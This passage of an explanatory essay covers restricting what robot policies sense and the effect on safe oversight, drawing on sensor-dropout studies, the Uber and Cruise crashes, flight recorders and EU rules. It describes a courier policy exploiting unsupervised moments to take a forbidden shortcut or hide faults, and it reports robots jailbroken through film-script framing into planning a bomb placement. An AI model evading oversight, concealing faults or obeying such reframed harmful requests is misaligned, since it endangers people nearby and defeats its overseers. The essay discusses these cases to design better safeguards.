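best success rate ≤ largest p for which D(p, R₀) ≤ I

For the courier, D(0.81, 0.25) is about 1.37 − 0.38, or roughly 1 bit, so the limit on its success rate is 0.81. This limit is valid but loose, since the courier can achieve only 0.50. With zero bits the limit falls to 0.25, the success rate from guessing, and with two bits it rises to 1.

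The limit is loose here because it depends on how many bits the sensor carries, not on what they are about. A noisy sensor that indicates the right room 81% of the time, and otherwise indicates each wrong room equally often, also carries one bit. A courier that followed it would succeed 81% of the time, so no tighter limit based only on I and R₀ could hold for every sensor.

An operator can use the upper limit on a robot's success rate to reject a restriction but not to approve one. If a hospital needs 95% of deliveries to succeed, a limit of 81% rules the sensor out before anyone builds the robot. A limit of 97% wouldn't show that the sensor was good enough, because the robot's actual success rate could still be below 95%.

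Majumdar and colleagues suggest that limits of this kind could also apply to an adversary. Suppose a courier's stored data carry only 0.1 bits about which of four equally likely rooms a patient is in. The formula then implies that a thief with no other information could name the room correctly at most 42% of the time, however good the thief's software.

### The same sensor in different tasks

The cost of removing a sensor depends on the task as well as on the sensor. The left-or-right signal carries one bit in each of these tasks:

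| Courier's task | Success without the signal | Success with it | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to the one right room | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Deliver to either room on the right side | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deliver to a cabinet that all four rooms share | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Switching the signal off does not reduce performance if the rooms share a cabinet, but it halves the success rate in the other two tasks. A signal that distinguished near rooms from far ones would also carry one bit, but it would be useless for finding the right side of the corridor.

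In one simulation, Majumdar and colleagues had a robot choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders. Its depth sensor measured distances along several rays, with some noise. They calculated with 95% confidence that no policy using 5 rays could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network using 50 rays avoided one about 86% of the time. Reducing the sensor from 50 rays to 5 would therefore lower the success rate by at least 7 percentage points, and better software couldn't make up the difference.

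In another example, the robot could lose all its sensing with only a small drop in its score. It moves along a row of five squares, with a wall at the left end, lava at the right end and the goal in the middle. It starts in a random square other than the lava and stays at the goal once it arrives. The moves "left, right, right" therefore bring it to the goal from any starting square. This plan earns an average of 3.425 points over five steps. A robot with a perfect sensor could go straight to the goal and earn 4.1, so removing the sensor lowers the score by about 16%. For a sensor that gives random readings, the formula's limit is 3.5, close to the score of the plan that uses no sensor.

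The limit is weaker for tasks in which a robot steers continuously, because the formula measures how much a sensor would reveal if the robot weren't reacting to it. A courier that doesn't steer could drift anywhere in the corridor, so each reading would reveal a lot, but one that steers well stays near the middle and learns little from each reading. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, use this difference to derive a tighter limit, expressed as the lowest possible penalty for poor performance.

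One test of the corrected lower limit on cost used a simulated car following a figure of eight. With an accurate position sensor, the limit was about 10% of the cost that a practical controller achieved. Without the correction, the limit was negative, which is useless because the cost can't fall below zero. In a simpler problem with a very noisy sensor, the corrected limit was more than 80% of the true minimum cost. The limit is therefore most informative about severe restrictions.

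### Cutting the cameras during a task

These limits assume the best possible policy, and a real policy can lose much more. *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAIL-Bench, a test released that September to measure what happens when a robot's cameras stop working partway through a job.

The test has 18 simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving food from the counter to a cabinet. Each task has 50 fixed scenes, which makes 900 in all. The robot has a camera on its wrist and two "third-person" cameras on its base, which show the arm and the wider scene. It first attempts each scene with all the cameras working. If it succeeds, the researchers record how long it took and run the same scene again, turning cameras off for the rest of the run at 30%, 45% or 60% of that time. In separate runs,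 they turn off the wrist camera, both third-person cameras, or all three. With all three off, the robot still has its instruction and its joint positions.

With all cameras on, the π0.5 model solved 362 of the 900 scenes. On the five pick-and-place tasks, it kept an average of 5.9% of its successes when it lost the wrist camera at the 30% mark, 23.9% when it lost both third-person cameras, and none when it lost all three. Later cuts did less damage. The model kept 20.0% when it lost the wrist camera at the 60% mark.

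One close-up camera therefore helped more than two wide views in pick-and-place tasks, but this isn't true of every job. π0.5 turned on the tap in 30 scenes. It still succeeded in all 30 when the researchers cut the third-person cameras at 30%, but failed in all 30 when they cut the wrist camera. Closing the fridge gave the opposite result. The model kept 70% of its successes without the wrist camera and 9% without the third-person cameras. An operator who wants to remove a camera needs to test the robot without it on the jobs the robot will do.

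### Training a robot for its restriction

A policy can depend on a sensor far more than the sensor helps it. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, trained simulated robot arms to pick up a cube, some with ordinary colour cameras only and some with depth images as well. They then blanked the depth images for arms that had trained with them. The success rates below, calculated from their results, cover three networks for processing images:

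| Image network | Trained and used with depth | Trained with depth, then blanked | Trained without depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.1% | 13.0% | 47.9% |
| DINOv2 | 84.8% | 50.7% | 76.2% |
| MoGe-2 | 77.8% | 25.0% | 69.0% |

Training the policy without depth images lowered performance by 8 or 9 percentage points, while removing them after training lowered it by between 34 and 53. Part of the larger drop came from how the researchers removed the images. They replaced each one with a flat surface at its median distance and marked it as valid, so the policy received false readings rather than missing ones.

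Rasool and colleagues also tested gaps in the depth images, which real depth cameras often produce. When gaps appeared only after training, some policies did worse than policies that had never had depth. Policies trained with gaps in about a sixth of the wrist image learned to rely on depth much less. Blanking depth then lowered the scores of the ResNet-18 and DINOv2 versions by fewer than 5 points, although the MoGe-2 version still lost 18. But depth with gaps no longer detectably helped any of the three pick up the cube.

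Developers can instead use masking, so that the policy can use a sensor but also work without it. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested this on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, including folding a towel and pulling out a plug. Their method estimates whether the policy relies most on its cameras, motor currents or instruction, and hides that input in up to 60% of the training examples. It also rewards the policy for relying on its inputs more evenly.

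In one test, the robot had a 10% chance of losing all its camera images each time it planned its next few movements. With these interruptions, an ordinary policy's successes fell from 14 in 30 trials to 2. A specially trained policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials both with and without the interruptions.

A policy trained with a randomly chosen input hidden, and without the reward for balance, succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials even with the cameras on. The targeted method also did worse than the ordinary policy at closing a zipper with full vision, succeeding in none of five attempts compared with three of five. Because each task had only five trials, the totals are more reliable than the results for any one task.

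Jiang, Xu and colleagues' method, called MINT, combines this kind of training with predicted images. During training, they left all the cameras on in 60% of cases, cut the wrist camera in 17% and the third-person cameras in another 17%, and cut everything in 6%. The policy received an explicit signal that a camera was missing. They applied MINT to π0.5 and to Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. The table gives the share of pick-and-place successes that each model kept after a cut at 30%:

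| Model | Wrist camera lost | Third-person cameras lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5.9% | 23.9% | 0% |
| π0.5 with MINT | 2.7% | 57.4% | 2.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 16.3% | 16.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 with MINT | 42.3% | 62.2% | 5.3% |

Almost half of the improvement in GR00T N1.5 needed no practice with missing cameras. The researchers gave another copy the same amount of extra training with every camera on, and let it use predicted images in the test. The overall score, which averages ordinary success with the shares kept after each kind of cut, rose from 0.246 to 0.351 for this copy and to 0.462 with full MINT.

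MINT didn't help everywhere. With the wrist camera cut at 30%, π0.5 did slightly worse on pick-and-place tasks with MINT than without it. There was no clear effect across all 18 tasks, where the share of its performance it kept changed by −1.0 percentage points (margin of error −6.8 to +4.4). It also did somewhat worse with MINT in several tests with doors, drawers, taps and navigation. The difference was most striking in opening the head of a stand mixer, where the original π0.5 still succeeded in 22 scenes after losing the wrist camera at 30%, while the version with MINT succeeded in 14.

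Jiang, Xu and colleagues also tested GR00T N1.5 on a real robot, the AgiBot G2. They trained it on 203 human demonstrations of four tabletop tasks: putting a cube in a drawer, putting a cube in a bowl, placing a cup on a plate and stacking cups. They ran ten trials per task with all cameras on and ten for each kind of camera loss. The version with MINT did better than the version without it under every kind of loss, and no worse with all cameras on.

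A robot trained for a restriction therefore usually loses less capability than one that loses a sensor after training. An operator who never wants a camera on the robot should choose a policy trained without one. If the camera will be off only in patients' rooms, the policy needs practice both with and without it. This practice need not make the robot worse at its normal work. With all cameras on, GR00T N1.5 solved 54.0% of scenes after training with missing views, compared with 53.2% after the same amount of ordinary training. However, *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) reports that an early version of the technique, which hid some sensors during training, slightly lowered final performance.

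### Predicted images

MINT's predicted images are useful when a camera breaks, but they can partly undo a restriction that an operator imposed on purpose. When the third-person cameras go off, a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) generates substitute images. It starts from the last real images and updates them using the robot's commands and the wrist camera's view. It also predicts what the wrist camera should show. The software stops using the predictions if this differs too much from the real wrist image, or after 64 steps (about three seconds) in any case.

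The software uses a cruder substitute for the wrist camera's view, measuring the motion between the last two images and shifting the most recent one accordingly. It does the same when every camera is off, because no real view is left to check a world model against.

Suppose a courier robot's camera switches off at the door of a patient's room, and the last real image shows the patient in bed. A predicted image could still show the patient, and anyone who broke into the robot could look at it. Prediction uses only information the robot already has in its stored images, working sensors and trained network, but it turns that information back into a picture. It can also cause persistence, where the predicted image still shows the patient lying down after they have got up.

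An operator who restricts a camera for privacy can leave out the predictions with a modest loss in performance. GR00T N1.5 scored 0.438 overall with missing-camera training alone and 0.462 with predictions added. The largest difference came when it lost the third-person cameras at 30%, where predictions raised the average share of successes it kept across all tasks from 40.5% to 50.4%. The operator should also delete the last real images when the camera turns off, because another program could use them to make the same predictions.

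### Searching for the least revealing sensor

Zhang and Shell developed a search that, for small problems, finds every sensor with which some plan is guaranteed to reach the goal. An operator can then choose the sensor that reveals the least.

The search tracks the set of places where the robot might be. From each set, it tries every action and every way a sensor could group the possible observations into readings. It then works backwards from the sets that lie entirely within the goal and keeps the groupings that always lead to one of those sets.

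Zhang and Shell tried this on a robot that starts in one of two places and has to reach a charger without falling down the stairs or hitting the walls of four offices. The model had 22 states and 11 observations. The search found 767 usable readings, and any set of them that covers all 11 observations makes a sufficient sensor. One such sensor distinguishes every position, as a satellite receiver might, while another registers only whether the robot has bumped into a wall. The robot could reach its charger with either, but a thief would learn far less from the record of bumps, unless the thief also had the robot's plan.

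Many of the sensors the search finds would be hard or impossible to build. Zhang and Shell therefore let the engineer add conditions, such as a fixed number of readings or a rule that each reading covers neighbouring observations. The number of options still grows quickly. For a robot on a circular track of six segments that measures its angle from a beacon, they found 2,183 suitable sensors if the measurements had no noise and 235,807 if they could be noisy. Their implementation of the search would not come close to handling a whole hospital.

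The operator can also specify what the robot must not learn. To keep a courier from knowing which of two wards it is in, for example, the search would discard every set of places that lies entirely within one ward. If no plan remains, the courier can't be sure of doing the job without learning which ward it is in, whatever sensor it has.

There may be no single least revealing sensor, because many pairs of sensors can't be ranked. If one sensor shows which side of the corridor the courier is on and another shows how far along it is, the operator has to decide which fact is more sensitive. The search also doesn't account for how long a plan takes. In Zhang and Shell's stairwell example, the robot could reach a charger without any sensor if bumping into walls did no harm, but it would need many steps. The blind agents in simulated houses also took longer routes.

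An operator can limit a robot's memory in a similar way. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, there is a unique smallest memory with which a robot can carry out a given plan. For example, a courier robot that has to stop at the third door needs to count doors but doesn't need a map. Finding a plan can require more information than carrying one out, so the operator could work out the route on another computer and load only the instructions onto the robot. The robot would then need help whenever something blocked the corridor.

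## How restrictions help or harm safe oversight

A courier robot that can't plan its own way around a blocked corridor relies on somebody else to notice the blockage. In general, the less information a robot has, the more the people and devices monitoring it need. A restriction that also withholds that information from them can make the robot harder to oversee.

### Three recipients of the same information

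Information about a robot and its surroundings can go to three recipients. The robot's policy uses it to choose actions. An independent safety controller, a separate device with its own sensors, uses it to detect danger and can stop the robot whatever the policy decides. A human overseer, such as a nurse watching the fleet screen or an engineer reading the log after an accident, uses it to step in or to correct the robot later.

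A restriction aids oversight only if it removes information from the policy and leaves it with the controller and the overseer. It can help only by changing what the policy does. For example, hiding the supervisor from the courier kept it from using the forbidden corridor when nobody was watching. The controller and the overseer have no reason to cheat like this, since their job is to carry out the operator's wishes. By Good's theorem, they therefore can't expect to do worse by having free information if they use it well. Without it, they may miss a mistake they could have stopped.

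Even when this condition is met, withholding information helps only if the policy is likely to misuse it and can work safely without it. The controller can also accidentally reveal the withheld information to the policy. For example, if the controller slows the courier whenever a person is near, the policy can infer from the wheel speed that someone is there.

A hospital may still decide to withhold images of patients from all three recipients. This can be the right decision for privacy, but it makes oversight harder, so the hospital may need to compensate, for example by making the courier drive more slowly.

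### The courier's camera, position and fault monitor

The same part of the courier can pass or fail this test, depending on where the operator cuts off the information.

| Information | A restriction that preserves oversight | A restriction that harms it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | The policy gets no images, but the controller has its own sensors and staff can view the corridor | Unplugging a depth camera that the controller also uses |
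| Position | The policy gets no coordinates, but wall antennas show staff where the courier is | Disabling the antennas as well |
| Faults | The policy gets no fault reports, but the controller and staff do | Switching off the fault monitor |

Unplugging the depth camera is risky because the laser scanner can miss a tabletop. If the controller relies on the camera to detect tabletops, the operator has to add another sensor that can detect them before unplugging it. The controller needs very little information about position. A magnetic strip in the floor could trigger a stop at the top of the stairs without giving anyone the courier robot's coordinates, though it would be only one part of a geofence.

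The fault monitor is the hardest case. An operator might withhold fault reports from the policy because a courier that learns from experience could find that each report leads to a stop for repairs. It might then avoid the ramp where its worn wheel slips, and the fault would go unnoticed. But the policy needs to know about the wheel to brake in time. At 1 m/s, a courier that brakes at 1 m/s² stops within half a metre. If the worn wheel halves its braking, it needs a full metre. The controller can bring the stopping distance back to half a metre by limiting the speed to about 0.7 m/s.

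The controller's own sensors matter because the failure of a shared sensor can make both the policy and the controller miss a person. Suppose the policy misses a person on 1 in 1,000 encounters and the controller on 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the person on 1 in 100,000 encounters. If they share a camera that fails to capture the person on 1 in 2,000 encounters, both miss the person at least 50 times as often.

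Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. When he and his colleagues tested robots controlled by large AI models, the robots refused direct commands to hurt someone but complied when a request was presented as dialogue for a film script. A commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as places to put a bomb. A brake that responds only to distance and speed would not stop a robot from planning this, but it would prevent collisions regardless of how a request was worded.

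### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat of the modified Volvo was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and videos in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

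Volvo had equipped the car with forward-collision warning and automatic braking systems that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These worked when a person drove, but Uber had designed the car to switch them off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake unit had no rule for which commands to follow if both companies' systems sent them.

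Uber's software also delayed emergency braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The driver got no alert when the delay began. If the software could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

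| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 2.5 | Volvo's warning would have sounded, according to Volvo's simulation |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic brakes would have started |
| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises an emergency and begins the delay |
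| 0.2 | The delay ends and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the steering wheel |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and the same model of Volvo. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

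The one-second delay probably mattered less than the missing Volvo system. Because Uber's software had to increase its braking gradually, braking for the full 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph.

The software also treated the woman as a new object each time it changed her classification. It ignored where she had been before, so it couldn't correctly predict that she was crossing the road. Investigators could later reconstruct her path from the car's recorded data.

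The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked such videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. The policy had therefore kept all its sensors while the independent controller was off and the human overseer wasn't watching, the reverse of a restriction that aids oversight.

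The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's systems on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system had priority when both triggered emergency braking. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and its software now braked hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

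Uber put a second employee in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The two problems that led to disabling Volvo's systems were real, but engineers could solve them. An operator who wants to switch off a monitoring module because it interferes with something else should try to fix the interference first.

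### The 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). She survived with injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. It found that the taxi had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got its own position wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi therefore drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

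This was a failure of self-knowledge; nobody had deliberately withheld the information from the taxi. An operator who restricts what a robot knows about its own body could cause a similar failure. Suppose the courier drives over a patient's drip line and the tube catches in a wheel. Without its fault monitor, the courier might treat the resistance as coming from a door sill and push harder.

An independent controller could follow a simpler rule, stopping the courier after any unexpected contact until a person has looked. This would require a bumper switch and a limit on motor current, but no understanding of the accident. The controller would sometimes stop the courier for a harmless bump, and staff would have to restart it. Such false alarms would be less of a problem in a hospital corridor than on a busy street.

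Cruise's regulators also lacked information that the company had. Cruise said in a statement that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the department, the company did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed these events for Cruise and reported that the company had tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that they received only part of it because of internet problems.

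Cruise commissioned both reviews, so the conclusion that it didn't intend to deceive anyone deserves more caution than Exponent's unflattering findings about the taxi. A judge ordered Cruise to submit the law firm's report to California's utilities regulator, and Cruise told the regulator it had released the report publicly. A robot's recordings help an overseer only if the overseer receives all the relevant parts, and an operator who lets the robot's maker keep the only copy depends on the maker to hand it over.

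### Recording accidents without recording patients

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to rely on what an airline chooses to disclose. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the same for robots. Their recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal data so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible. They also argued that people are unlikely to trust robots without this transparency. Researchers have since built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Under the draft standard, a robot can't read its own recorder, so an operator can withhold a sensor reading from the robot's control policy and still keep it for investigators.

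Recording what a robot senses conflicts with privacy, since the images that explain an accident may also show a patient being wheeled to surgery. Schafer and Edwards (2017), in *I spy, with my little sensor*, suggest that people will be less likely to interfere with a robot's sensors if they know it treats their data fairly. Such a robot would collect only the data it needs to move safely, use them for nothing else and destroy them afterwards. A robot's flight recorder can't fully follow this rule, because investigators need the data after the robot has finished using them.

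One compromise is to record images in a short loop and save them only after an incident. The courier could keep the last 30 seconds and, after a collision, save those and the next 30. Recording has to continue after the impact because the worst part of an incident may come later, as when the Cruise taxi dragged the woman.

A bumper switch, a stop by the safety controller or a button for staff should trigger saving the images, rather than the courier's policy. These would be more reliable, because a robot that misjudges what happened to it might not register a collision, and the loop would then overwrite the evidence.

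An image loop also misses slow changes. If the courier gradually learns to avoid the nurses' station, no single trip will look like an incident. To catch these changes, the operator can keep a longer record without images, with entries such as "took the detour" or "obstacle at 0.4 metres". This record still shows when the courier visited each room, so the hospital should limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

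### Logging and oversight rules in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which would normally include a hospital courier robot. If such a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor must receive information that gives a "complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must not be able to run while this supervisory function is off. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives it orders. Finally, it must work in a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles, or both if the risks require it.

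These rules are close to the test of the three recipients. A hospital could withhold the courier's position from its policy, provided that the courier remained safe, but it could not also hide the position from a supervisor who needs it. The regulation also limits when a machine can run with a protective device disabled. Normally, dangerous movements are then possible only while a person keeps operating a control, and only under reduced risk. Uber's test car worked the other way round, with Volvo's protection off whenever the software was driving. (Road cars fall under other laws.)

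The regulation also requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which should include restrictions made through a software setting. The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If its behaviour can evolve through learning, it must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for one year. The manufacturer keeps the log and the decision data only to prove compliance when a national authority asks, so they don't replace a flight recorder that accident investigators can use.

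The EU's AI Act contains broader duties to log events and allow human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The stated reason is delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

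Equivalent duties will apply to most robots through machinery law instead. The same amendment exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the European Commission to add matching ones to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A courier robot that identified patients by their faces could still fall directly under the AI Act from December 2027, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes remote biometric identification. A hospital that removed this ability could protect its patients' privacy and might also avoid some legal duties.

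### Objections to relying on restrictions

One objection to restricting a robot is that it can't report what it doesn't know. A courier without a camera can't warn staff that a patient has fallen in the corridor, and one without fault reports can't request a repair. Other people or devices can fill these gaps only if they cover the same places and times. Corridor cameras, for example, can't show what happens inside a lift. Where nobody else can observe the robot, the operator should leave the sensor on or keep the robot out. The robot can also report that a reading is missing, unless the operator has a reason to hide the restriction from it.

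A partial removal can also give the operator false confidence if it goes unnoticed. Suppose the operator believes the courier can no longer detect its supervisor, and so lets the supervisor be absent on 60% of trips instead of 30%. If the courier can still tell when nobody is there, it takes the forbidden shortcut twice as often.

Changing the hidden fact, as in the test for persistence, can reveal the problem. But a restriction can also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to the missing information. For example, suppressing a language model's awareness of being tested also directly weakened its refusals. The operator should therefore keep the safety controller and the usual level of supervision until the restriction has worked in real use, and work out beforehand how much harm the robot could do if the restriction failed.

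Hidden restrictions can also weaken people's trust in a robot. Schafer and Edwards point out that people protect their privacy by judging what others can perceive, for example by whispering or moving out of sight. This doesn't work if a robot has sensors they don't know about, or if its "eyes" suggest that it sees only what is in front of it. Misjudging a robot's senses can also be physically dangerous when it senses less than people expect. A nurse who sees a lens on the courier may step in front of it, expecting it to stop, without knowing that its policy receives no images.

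The remedy is to withhold information from the policy but tell people about the restriction. Staff and patients should know what the courier can detect, what it records and who can see the recordings. Schafer and Edwards acknowledge that this openness carries a risk, since a vandal who knows where the sensors are can cover them with paint. The operator can explain what a sensor does without publishing how to disable it.

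Being open about a restriction is harder when it hides an off switch or a test from the robot. A courier robot with a camera and a language model could read a poster about its off switch. The operator can brief staff in a room the robot doesn't enter and keep the details out of its messages, but the more people know, the more likely the robot is to find out. I think this is a good reason not to let anyone's safety depend on a robot not knowing about its controls.

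### What to record and test first

Before relying on a restriction, the operator should write down:

- which information the policy loses, and why the policy would be likely to misuse it
- where the controller and the overseer will get the same information
- who can reverse the restriction, and how anyone would notice
- what the robot should do when it needs the missing information
- who knows about the restriction, including staff and patients

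The operator should then test whether the safety controller works without help from the policy. For the courier, this could mean sending it towards a dummy while its main software ignores every obstacle. If the controller stops the courier in all 300 tests, the operator can be about 95% confident that the controller fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions. The tests should include tabletops, dark corridors and people lying on the floor.

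Ordinary use is a poor substitute for staged tests. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The test drivers sometimes encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber trained them to handle this, but it had not designed its software to account for such people.

The operator should also test the overseers, for example by staging a fault during an ordinary shift and measuring how long they take to notice it and stop the courier. If they often miss the fault, a better alarm will probably help more than an instruction to pay attention. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. Someone who didn't watch the staged incident should then try to work out from the log alone what the courier detected, what it did and which restrictions were active. If they can't, the operator needs to improve the log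 before a real accident happens.
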